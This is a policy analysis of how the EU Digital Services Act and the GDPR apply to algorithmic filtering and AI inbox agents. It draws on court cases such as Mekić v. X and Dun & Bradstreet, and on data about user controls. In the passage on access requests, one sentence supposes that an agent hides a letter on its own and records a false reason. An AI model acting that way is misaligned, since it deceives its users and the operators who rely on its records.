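| Basis | Dutch rulings in preliminary proceedings | The Commission decided the category. The rest is a reading of the text. | A reading of the text, with no known ruling |

The Digital Services Act clearly covers Facebook's feed. Facebook is an online platform because it stores people's posts and shows them to the public at their request, and its feed determines what each user sees.

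ChatGPT search is a harder case because of how the law is drafted. Articles 25 and 27 apply to "providers of online platforms", and the DSA treats search engines as a separate category. Article 38 covers very large search engines as well, but only for their recommender systems, which the law defines as systems "used by an online platform". Read literally, these definitions could mean that Article 38 doesn't apply to anything a search engine does.

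That probably isn't what legislators intended. Recital 94 and a European Parliament summary both say that very large search engines should offer options without profiling. For ChatGPT, this might mean answers that ignore what the service has learned from the user's earlier conversations. The Commission could settle the question when it begins to supervise OpenAI under these rules.

An AI inbox falls outside the three articles for more basic reasons:

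1. An online platform stores information and disseminates it to the public at a user's request.
2. "The public" means a potentially unlimited number of people. In recital 14, the European Parliament and Council explain that email and private messaging don't qualify, because the sender chooses a finite number of recipients.
3. An email service is therefore not an online platform, so software that sorts its mail can't be a recommender system in the legal sense.

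The definition covers systems that suggest or prioritise information, including in response to a search. An AI inbox does both with the clinic's notice, so it would fit the definition well if the definition did not refer to platforms. But the clinic sent the notice to one patient, not to the public.

Gmail's search doesn't meet the definition of a search engine either, because it searches one mailbox, not "in principle, all websites". Gmail users also can't rely on the rules for Google's web search. Under Recital 15, when a company runs several services, the DSA's provisions apply only to those within their scope.

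The Act partly covers some messaging services. According to Recital 14, the duties for platforms may apply to public groups and open channels, where the sender doesn't determine who can read a message. A messaging app that ranks posts from open channels might have to state its main criteria for ranking them, but it wouldn't have to do so for private messages.

Email companies have some duties under the DSA, because the law counts web-based email among the intermediary services it regulates. Under Article 14, their terms must describe the restrictions they impose on what users provide, including the tools they use for content moderation. A spam filter could fall under this rule. But the DSA defines content moderation as action against content that is illegal or breaks the service's terms, so an agent that archives an appointment notice because it seems unimportant isn't moderating content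 under that definition.

Suppose a user connects ChatGPT to a mailbox and asks which of the day's emails matter. The designation doesn't obviously cover this request, because it involves no web search. If regulators accept that chat is a related system, OpenAI might have to consider in its yearly assessment whether such summaries could cause systemic harm. The user still wouldn't gain a right to a summary that isn't based on profiling, or to a list of omitted emails.

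Whether the act covers an agent that gathers news depends on how the agent works. An agent that searches the whole web in response to a question resembles ChatGPT search, though Article 38 wouldn't apply until the Commission had designated the agent as very large. An agent that summarises five newspapers chosen by the user doesn't search all websites, and if it shows the digest only to that user, it doesn't disseminate anything to the public. It would probably fall outside all three articles, however many people used it.

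### What a non-profiled option can expose

Where the law requires a non-profiled option, users can compare it with the profiled one, as researchers have done with ranked and chronological feeds. Suppose a news service chooses 20 stories a day from a pool of 100 that includes ten about tenants' rights. If it ignored topic, it would show about two of those ten. The table gives three hypothetical reasons why a tenant might see none.

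| Why the stories are missing | Number in the profiled version | Number in the non-profiled version |
|---|---|---|
| The service has learned that this reader usually skips them | 0 | About 2 |
| The operator demotes them for everyone | 0 | 0 |
| The operator demotes them for people it has identified as tenants | 0 | About 2 |

A random selection of 20 stories would include none about tenants' rights on roughly one day in ten, so the reader should compare the two versions for at least a week.

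A reader who compares the two versions can tell that stories are missing in the first and third cases, but not which of the two explanations is right. In the second case the comparison doesn't help, because the operator has slanted both versions without profiling anyone. The reader could correctly conclude that the profile made no difference, but wrongly assume that the selection was fair. To discover that stories were missing, the reader would need a source outside the service, such as another company's digest or the newspapers themselves.

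Article 38 helps most in the third case, because an operator can't single out tenants without using information about its readers. A version that doesn't use profiling therefore removes one kind of targeted filtering, provided the operator applies the rule honestly. But the same company builds both versions, and users can't see which data goes into either.

The Commission can require a very large service to hand over data about its algorithms, including test results, and to explain how they work. The service must also undergo independent audits and keep the documents behind each risk assessment for at least three years. If an operator's tests showed that a ranking buried stories about tenants' rights, those documents might contain the result. But Freshfields' *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA* warns that technical documentation of machine-learning systems is often difficult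 to understand in isolation. An assessment of systemic risks is also unlikely to examine what happened to one person's search results.

Extending Article 38 to email would add little for most users. A triage agent needs personal data to judge whether a message matters to the user, and without it the agent might rank a stranger's advertisement above the clinic's notice. Gmail and Outlook users can already get a view that doesn't rely on profiling by sorting the ordinary inbox by date. None of the three articles requires Google or Microsoft to keep that view, or to mark the emails in it that the agent left out of its summary.

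## What does data protection law entitle a person to know about filtering?

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers private mailboxes, unlike the DSA's rules on ranking. It applies to personal data, meaning almost any information about an identifiable person, and an AI inbox can't work without such data. Article 22 limits the decisions software may make about people by itself. Article 15 lets people ask what data a company holds about them and how it uses that data.

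### A right to an explanation?

Under Article 22, people have a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or "similarly significantly affects" them. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

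Article 15 of the GDPR entitles anyone to a copy of their personal data. For automated decisions, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the expected consequences.

Lawyers disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to have an individual decision explained. The word "explanation" appears in recital 71 but not among the safeguards in Article 22, and recitals help to interpret a law but do not create rights. On that reading, a general description of the system would be enough. Others argued that nobody can contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) accepted this argument in 2025.

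A second dispute matters more for email. Metikoš (2023) explains that it is unclear whether Article 15(1)(h) covers every automated decision or only those that fall under Article 22. If it covers only Article 22 decisions, users have no right to learn the logic behind most discards, because most don't affect them significantly.

### SCHUFA: when a score is a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that lenders use to judge applicants. In December 2023 the CJEU ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The agency therefore has to comply with Article 22 too, as Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so people don't have to invoke it.

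Suppose an employer's agent ranks 300 emailed job applications and a recruiter opens only the top 20. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the ranking is probably the decision, even if the recruiter writes the rejections. SCHUFA fits a private inbox less well, because the person who relies on the score is also the person who loses the message.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: how much a company must explain

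An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too weak. But the information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her suggested that her credit was very good.

The CJEU held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, in a form the person can understand. It can't use the system's complexity as a reason to refuse, and sending a mathematical formula or a list of every step isn't enough.

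The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much the result would have changed if CK's personal data had been different. In the same way, an email operator could tell a patient, "The agent would have shown this message if you had replied to the clinic in the past year." That statement could be true but leave out a more important criterion, as when a bank mentions an applicant's income but not its preference for another group.

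An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted CK to receive enough information to check the explanation herself, including the formula, the value assigned to each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. Such a list could expose a false explanation, just as comparing two similar emails could.

The CJEU didn't give CK a right to see the list. If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. National law can't deny access to trade secrets as a general rule, as Austria's did. The CJEU ruled more than five years after an Austrian court first decided in CK's favour.

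### Mekić v. X

Two Dutch rulings applied data protection law and the Digital Services Act (DSA) to filtering. In October 2023 Danny Mekić, a PhD candidate with more than 20,000 followers on X, criticised an EU plan to scan private chats for child abuse material. X's detection software flagged his post, which contained the Dutch word for child pornography.

X restricted Mekić's account for five days, until a further review found that the post hadn't broken its rules. During that time his posts didn't appear in search results or in the timelines of people who didn't follow him. X didn't tell him when the restriction began or when it ended. He found out because other users told him they couldn't find his account.

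An X user asked X for his data on 13 October. A month later X referred him to its privacy policy, so he took the company to court, representing himself. The Amsterdam district court decided the data protection case on 4 July 2024 (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2024).

X argued that the decision wasn't automated because people had set the software's parameters. The court disagreed, since no person had taken part in the decision to restrict this account. It also found that the restriction affected Mekić significantly. He used the account to promote himself professionally, and being associated with child abuse could have led to a report to an American organisation and perhaps to his exclusion from the United States. The court took that risk into account even though it had no evidence that X had reported him.

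The court held that X should have told Mekić about the restriction when imposing it. It gave X one month to answer his request in full, with a penalty of €4,000 for each day of delay. X had to disclose his reputation scores and labels, and his records in Guano, an internal system that lists every action taken on an account. Mekić had no right to the algorithm, and he didn't get data from an alleged blacklist because he couldn't show that he was on it.

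The next day, the Court of Amsterdam (2024) ruled in Mekić's separate DSA case that X had also breached its duty to give him a statement of reasons. Leerssen (2024) reports in *The DSA's first shadow banning case* that Mekić won the $1.87 he had asked for, the share of his subscription fee for the days of the restriction. He had used the European Small Claims Procedure, which X told the court allows no appeal.

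X appealed the data protection ruling. It had given Mekić his Guano notes but blacked out large parts as trade secrets, and he had received only about 10% of his data, according to MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026). The Amsterdam Court of Appeal read the full notes and rejected most of the redactions on 14 April 2026, according to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026). For example, the court found that X hadn't shown that disclosing a few spam-filter labels, some of them outdated, would endanger the filter. X could withhold employees' names. It could also withhold the exact times of automated actions, because these might help people who run bots, but it had to give the dates.

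The Dutch state secretary for justice, van Bruggen, told parliament that the ruling applies Article 15 without reinterpreting it and shows that companies can refuse access only in exceptional circumstances (*Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak*, 2026). By then Mekić had spent two and a half years seeking the records behind a five-day restriction.

### When a hidden email is significant

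Under the EU guidelines that the district court cited, an effect is significant if it is large or important enough to deserve attention. The decision must be able to substantially affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, to have a lasting effect or, at the extreme, to exclude or discriminate against someone. No court appears to have applied this test to a triage agent, so the last column below is only an interpretation of the test.

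| Hidden email | What the recipient could lose | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| A shop's newsletter | A discount | Almost certainly not |
| A clinic's notice of a changed appointment | Time, or needed treatment | Depends on the treatment |
| A job offer that expires on Friday | The job | Probably |
| A court notice with a deadline | Possibly the case | Probably |

Systematic filtering fits this test badly. Each of nine newsletters from a tenants' association may be trivial, but losing all nine could keep a tenant from learning about a rent dispute. Article 22 refers to "a decision", so it is unclear whether the tenant could have the nine filtering decisions considered together.

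The user's ability to open the ordinary inbox probably doesn't stop the discard from being solely automated, though the operator could argue that it does. The district court counted human involvement only when someone with the authority to change a decision reviews it using all the relevant data, and users can't review a discard they don't know about.

The operator could also argue that the user agreed to the filtering by switching the agent on. If that counted as explicit consent, Article 22 would allow the discard, but the user could still contest it and ask for an explanation. Operators would need explicit consent to filter many medical emails anyway, because Article 22 has stricter rules for decisions based on health data.

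The district court's requirement to tell people about a significant decision when it happens would be hard to apply when an agent wrongly discards an item, because the agent has already misjudged how much the item matters.

### Claims by recipients and senders

Recipients can use the ordinary right to a copy of their data even if no discard was significant. Personal data can include opinions and assessments about someone, so this right probably covers the agent's importance scores and inferences about the user's interests. Guano is much like a discard log, and a user could request a similar log from an email operator. But Article 15 gives access to existing records and doesn't oblige the operator to create them. Gmail's Priority Inbox deleted the data it extracted from each message after training, so a later request could have recovered little of it.

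The GDPR protects only individuals, so the tenants' association couldn't make a request, although its secretary could ask for data about herself. If an employer's AI agent discarded a job applicant's email, the applicant would have one of the strongest claims, because recital 71 gives recruitment without human intervention as an example of a significant decision.

A stranger who offers work to a private individual would have a weaker claim, because the answer could reveal the recipient's habits and relationships, and a sender's access must not harm other people's rights. Otherwise, a former partner who won't leave someone alone could use the GDPR to find out whether their messages were getting through.

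### Who has to answer?

The duty to answer falls on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to use the data. Article 2 exempts individuals who process data purely for personal or household purposes. A patient who runs an open-weight model on a laptop to sort private email therefore owes senders no explanation. The patient has no operator to ask about the filtering but can inspect the software's records. A landlord who used the same software for tenants' messages couldn't rely on the exemption, because renting out flats is a business.

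The household exemption doesn't extend to companies that provide the tools. If Google runs the agent, it still has its own duties even though the mailbox is private. Responsibility is harder to assign when a user writes the instructions, a small company supplies the agent and a third company runs the model. SCHUFA suggests that responsibility depends on who produces the score. The small company might argue that it only processes mail on the user's behalf. The user would then be the controller and might be exempt, which could leave a sender with nobody to ask about the filtering.

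### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to several digital laws, including the GDPR, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, companies could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that this would move Article 22 of the GDPR away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The change could make it easier for companies that sell inbox agents to rely on the contract exception.

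Member states appear to have dropped the proposed changes to Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) circulated on 20 February, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the apparent removal of the changes. Governments were still commenting on that draft in March. The Omnibus changes to the AI Act followed a separate, faster procedure, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026), so their adoption didn't settle the future of Article 22.

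### What an access request can detect

Users don't have to give a reason for an access request, so they could make one without suspecting a problem. But the reply might list thousands of discarded items, and the user would need some idea of what to look for. The reply could also arrive too late, because companies normally have a month to answer, and the patient in the doctor's letter example had two weeks to repeat a blood test.

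Leerssen notes that search delisting is relatively easy to prove, because anyone can search for the account, whereas demotion in a feed is subtler. Email filtering is even harder to prove, because outsiders can't see the recipient's mailbox. Mekić had other users to tell him that something was wrong, but the clinic may be the only one able to tell the patient.

For a user who already suspects something, an access request can be much more effective than random checks, which would probably miss a single hidden letter. If the operator's records contain a rule that blocks a lawyer's address, an honest reply would reveal it. A dishonest operator could leave the rule out, and the user might find out only if a court inspected the records. If the model hid the letter on its own and recorded a false reason, the operator might pass that reason on in good faith.

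One person's records also can't show how the agent treats everyone else, although volunteers could donate their replies to researchers. Under Article 58, however, data protection authorities can demand all the personal data and information they need for their work. An authority that received the tenant's complaint could therefore ask the operator for records from other mailboxes.

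## Do people use the tools that let them inspect and adjust filters?

An access request helps only the people who send one, and most of the other tools also need the user to open, read or press something. In the example mailbox, reading all 3,000 of a month's discards at 10 seconds each would take eight hours and 20 minutes, while reading a random 150 would take 25 minutes. But most of the evidence comes from social media, where few people click on comparable tools even once.

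### How many people use them

In August 2025 the European Commission invited bids for research into "how often users interact with options to better control their recommendations", according to Fabbri. By then the Digital Services Act had for about two years required the largest platforms to offer a feed not based on profiling.

Some of the best recent figures come from American lawsuits over harm to young users. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) collects internal data from Meta and TikTok that the lawsuits made public.

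| Tool | How it starts | Share of users |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram's "Not Interested" button, November 2023 to April 2024 | The user presses it | 0.029% |
| Instagram's break reminders | The user turns them on | 0.4% of teenagers |
| TikTok's sleep reminders, January 2024 to January 2025 | The user turns them on | 0.7–1.8% |
| TikTok's screen-time breaks, same period | The user turns them on | About 1.5% |
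| TikTok's daily time limit reminders, same period | On by default | 77–91% |

Only the "Not Interested" button adjusts a filter. The other tools limit screen time, and none of the figures measures how often people open an explanation. Most of the figures became public through the plaintiffs' filings and experts, and the companies say they haven't had a full chance to present their own evidence.

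TikTok also reported that 2.6 million people in the EU had filtered out keywords or hashtags by March 2025. It didn't give a percentage, but as a very large platform, it has at least 45 million monthly users there, so the share can't be much above 6% and is probably far lower.

Meta made its chronological feeds easier to find and keep in the Netherlands in January 2026, so the Dutch usage figures should be the most interesting. But Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026), an account of the months after the change, doesn't report how many people use those feeds. Fabbri ends his account by asking whether people will use the control at all.

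### Why so few people use them

Some people don't know that the tools exist. TikTok found that 37% of users were aware of its screen-time tools. Lack of awareness can't fully explain the low use, though. If 37% knew about the tools and 1.5% used the breaks, only about one in 25 of those who knew used them, although the two figures may describe different groups or years. In the Netherlands, *Neem de macht over je tijdlijn* (2026), from the country's main consumer association, Consumentenbond, told readers that Facebook and Instagram would now remember the choice of a chronological feed and explained how to set it.

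Many controls are also hard to reach. An expert for the plaintiffs counted seven steps to adjust TikTok's screen-time settings. DSA Observatory's *Investigation* found limited access to non-profiled feeds on Facebook, TikTok and Snapchat. In March EDRi (2026) complained that YouTube had made its non-profiled option "counter-intuitive and difficult to access". By contrast, Sitra's *How to turn off recommendation algorithms on the main social media platforms* gives LinkedIn full marks for usability, because people can switch feeds from the top of the page or change the default in their settings.

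Companies seem to agree that the placement of these controls matters. Meta has objected to draft European guidelines that would make platforms present profiled and non-profiled options equally, arguing that the law doesn't require this. Yet Instagram wants people to find Your Algorithm, which lets them choose topics to see more or less of. In June its head, Adam Mosseri, showed prototypes that open it with a swipe rather than through a buried setting, according to The Next Web's *Instagram wants to make algorithm customisation a core part of the app* (2026). Your Algorithm adjusts personal ranking, whereas a non-profiled feed turns it off.

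People may also give up on a control because it does little. In the largest test of whether such controls work, Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (2022), 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop recommending" button to YouTube videos. Pressing the button sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or, in a control group, none. The researchers then measured how often YouTube recommended similar videos.

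| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented, compared with no feedback |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

YouTube replied that it doesn't intend its controls to block whole topics. That is a fair objection to the 43% figure, because Mozilla counted similar videos from other channels, which YouTube doesn't claim the button will stop. The objection is weaker for "Not interested". Mozilla's study is old, but in the more recent test with cloned TikTok accounts, unwanted topics also often returned after someone pressed TikTok's "Not interested" button.

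People may make little use of the buttons and still try to shape their feeds in other ways. In interviews for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), people described lingering on posts they wanted more of, refreshing the feed and following accounts just to influence the ranking. One had followed 6,000 accounts. Twelve participants had stopped using a platform or switched to another when its recommendations no longer suited them or became repetitive. An email user could similarly open every message from the clinic to teach the agent that the clinic matters, but they can only open the messages they can find.

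Finally, people may be satisfied with the filter or tired of making choices. Mosseri told an Australian press briefing in September 2026 that engagement can fall by as much as 50% on a chronological feed and that satisfaction also drops sharply. Australia was consulting on a law that would make platforms prompt users to turn ranking off, so he had a reason to stress the drawbacks. In *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*, Constantin (2026) points out that legislators see high engagement as the harm, so they would want it to fall. But Mosseri's claim about satisfaction fits the earlier finding that Twitter users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall.

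People may also ignore a control because they don't need it. In a small test of PILOT, the tool for building Bluesky feeds, nine of ten participants used buttons on individual posts, but only four typed a request in their own words. Goyal and colleagues report that the others didn't because they had already built what they wanted.

Surveys suggest much more dissatisfaction. Expert reports disagree on whether 20% or 59% of TikTok users told the company they wanted more screen-time tools. People vs Big Tech's *Poll Shows 61% of EU Citizens Want Social Media Behavioural Profiling-based Recommender Systems Turned Off* describes a 2024 YouGov poll that found a majority against profiled feeds, though the group campaigns against them. People can sincerely want something turned off and still not bother to do it, especially if it keeps turning back on. The Amsterdam court considered this choice fatigue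 when it ruled against Meta.

Meta could help distinguish between these explanations by publishing how many people used the chronological feeds in the Netherlands and Belgium before and after January 2026. If use rose only in the Netherlands, the old design had probably kept people from using the feeds. The comparison would be imperfect because Dutch users also learned about the feeds from news of the court case.

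### Does an unused tool protect anyone?

Critics argue that user controls shift responsibility from companies to users. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the Digital Services Act, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that European law makes platforms responsible for their effects on users. TikTok called the findings inaccurate and said it already offered tools such as sleep reminders, according to Digital Watch's *TikTok accused of breaching EU digital safety rules*. TikTok's own data show that fewer than 2% of users had turned those reminders on. An internal document described minors as having "minimal ability to self-regulate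 effectively".

An email operator that gave the patient a list of 3,000 discarded emails could similarly defend itself by saying that the clinic's notice was there for anyone who looked.

An unused tool may also reassure people. When Instagram extended Your Algorithm to the main feed, a Social Media Today journalist wrote, without data, that "people won't use it, of course" but that having the option seemed to quiet criticism. Still, a user who knows that a discard log exists might open the ordinary inbox less often, which would leave them worse off unless they read the log.

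Even if few people use these tools, a few people can check a platform for everyone. After the court ruling, Bits of Freedom spent months testing Facebook and Instagram with the help of users, technical and legal experts, and other consumer organisations. Meta often showed different groups different versions of the same screen, so the testers couldn't easily tell an experiment from a bug or a failure to comply. By August, Bits of Freedom had concluded that Meta appeared to be following all the orders. This work benefits every Dutch user, including those who will never open the menu.

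A very small share of users can also produce a lot of evidence about a filter's mistakes. Suppose a triage agent has a million users with mailboxes like the one in the example, and 0.029% of them check five random discards a day. Those 290 people would make 43,500 checks a month and find about 130 wrongly discarded messages, enough to expose a strong bias against a common type of sender.

This protection depends on users sharing the same problem. A menu's design or an instruction to demote a competitor is the same for millions of people. The protection doesn't help one tenant whose agent hides a lawyer's letter, so for private email the reply is only a partial answer to the critics.

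Professional auditors can also check the wrong thing. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examines audits under the DSA. In one, YouTube's auditors compared recommendations before and after changing the settings and concluded that the settings worked. The paper objects that such tests overlook whether users understand the options and notice any difference. A control could therefore pass the audit even if almost nobody found it.

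### Designs that need less attention

The table estimates how much checking each design would require, assuming 10 seconds an item, and shows whether the design could recover Monday's notice from the clinic in time for Wednesday's appointment.

| Design | Checking time a month | Could it save the appointment? |
|---|---|---|
| Read every discard on the day it arrives | 8 hours 20 minutes | Yes |
| Read five random discards a day | 25 minutes | 5% chance |
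| Read 35 random discards once a week | 25 minutes | 5% chance, if the review is before the appointment |
| Get one alert a day about an unusual discard | 5 minutes | If the notice triggers the alert |
| Have a second model flag 28 discards a month | Under 5 minutes | If it flags the notice in time |
| Always show mail from known senders | None | If the clinic is a known sender |

Alerts take little of the user's attention because they appear only when something looks wrong, such as when the agent discards a third email in a row from someone whose mail it used to show. Ordinary software should decide what counts as unusual. A single letter from an unfamiliar lawyer would probably not trigger the three-email rule. People also dismiss interruptions. An undated TikTok study found that 91% of users watched less than five seconds of the videos telling them to take a break.

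A prompt may work better if it is about a specific item. *Compass* (2026) describes a short-video feed that notifies users when a video matches one of their stored preferences and lets them confirm or reject that preference. The test was very small, with eight people using this version and seven using one that made them leave the feed to change their preferences. The prompts also appear beside videos the user can already see, whereas an email program would have to prompt users about a hidden message, for example "You asked to hide newsletters. Should that include the tenants' association's?"

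A weekly review is better for correcting the filter than for rescuing urgent mail. It could group discards by sender, so that the association's nine missing emails took up one line. Participants in the PILOT study expected to use some of its controls for setup or occasional maintenance, but people tend to predict their own behaviour badly.

Protective defaults have the strongest evidence of reaching people (77–91% for TikTok's), but they don't necessarily change much for the people they reach. In TikTok's own tests, its screen-time tools reduced minors' use by only about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 on weekends. TikTok's leadership had approved such tools on the condition that they cut time on the app by no more than 5%. An email operator that advertises a short inbox would have a similar reason to keep its defaults weak. A default that showed five extra messages a day would take the user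 the same 25 minutes a month as random checks, but the user wouldn't have to remember to look.

Suggesting settings is a middle option between setting a default and leaving people to choose for themselves. *Leveraging Personalization To Facilitate Privacy* (2014) found that 59% of people offered personalised Facebook privacy settings said they were likely to apply them, compared with 47% of those offered the most popular settings. The study measured intentions, which seem to be a poor guide to behaviour, judging by the TikTok figures.

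Users could also delegate the checking. An employer could choose protective settings for all its staff if the operator allowed it, which Google doesn't yet do for AI Inbox. A consumer group could publish a tested set of rules for people to install, or run experiments with invented users. *Why am I seeing this* (2024) tested a tool for such experiments, in which 15 people changed details of made-up profiles to see how the ads changed. It reports that they managed to check their suspicions about targeting, but they needed to have a suspicion before they could test it.

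Delegation also fails if it takes effort to set up. Instagram lets parents supervise a teenager's account, but the parent and teenager must both complete several steps to start, and in March 2025 only 0.38% of its young American users were enrolled. A second model that checks an inbox would probably need to be on from the start, and the user would have to trust another company with their mail before seeing any benefit.
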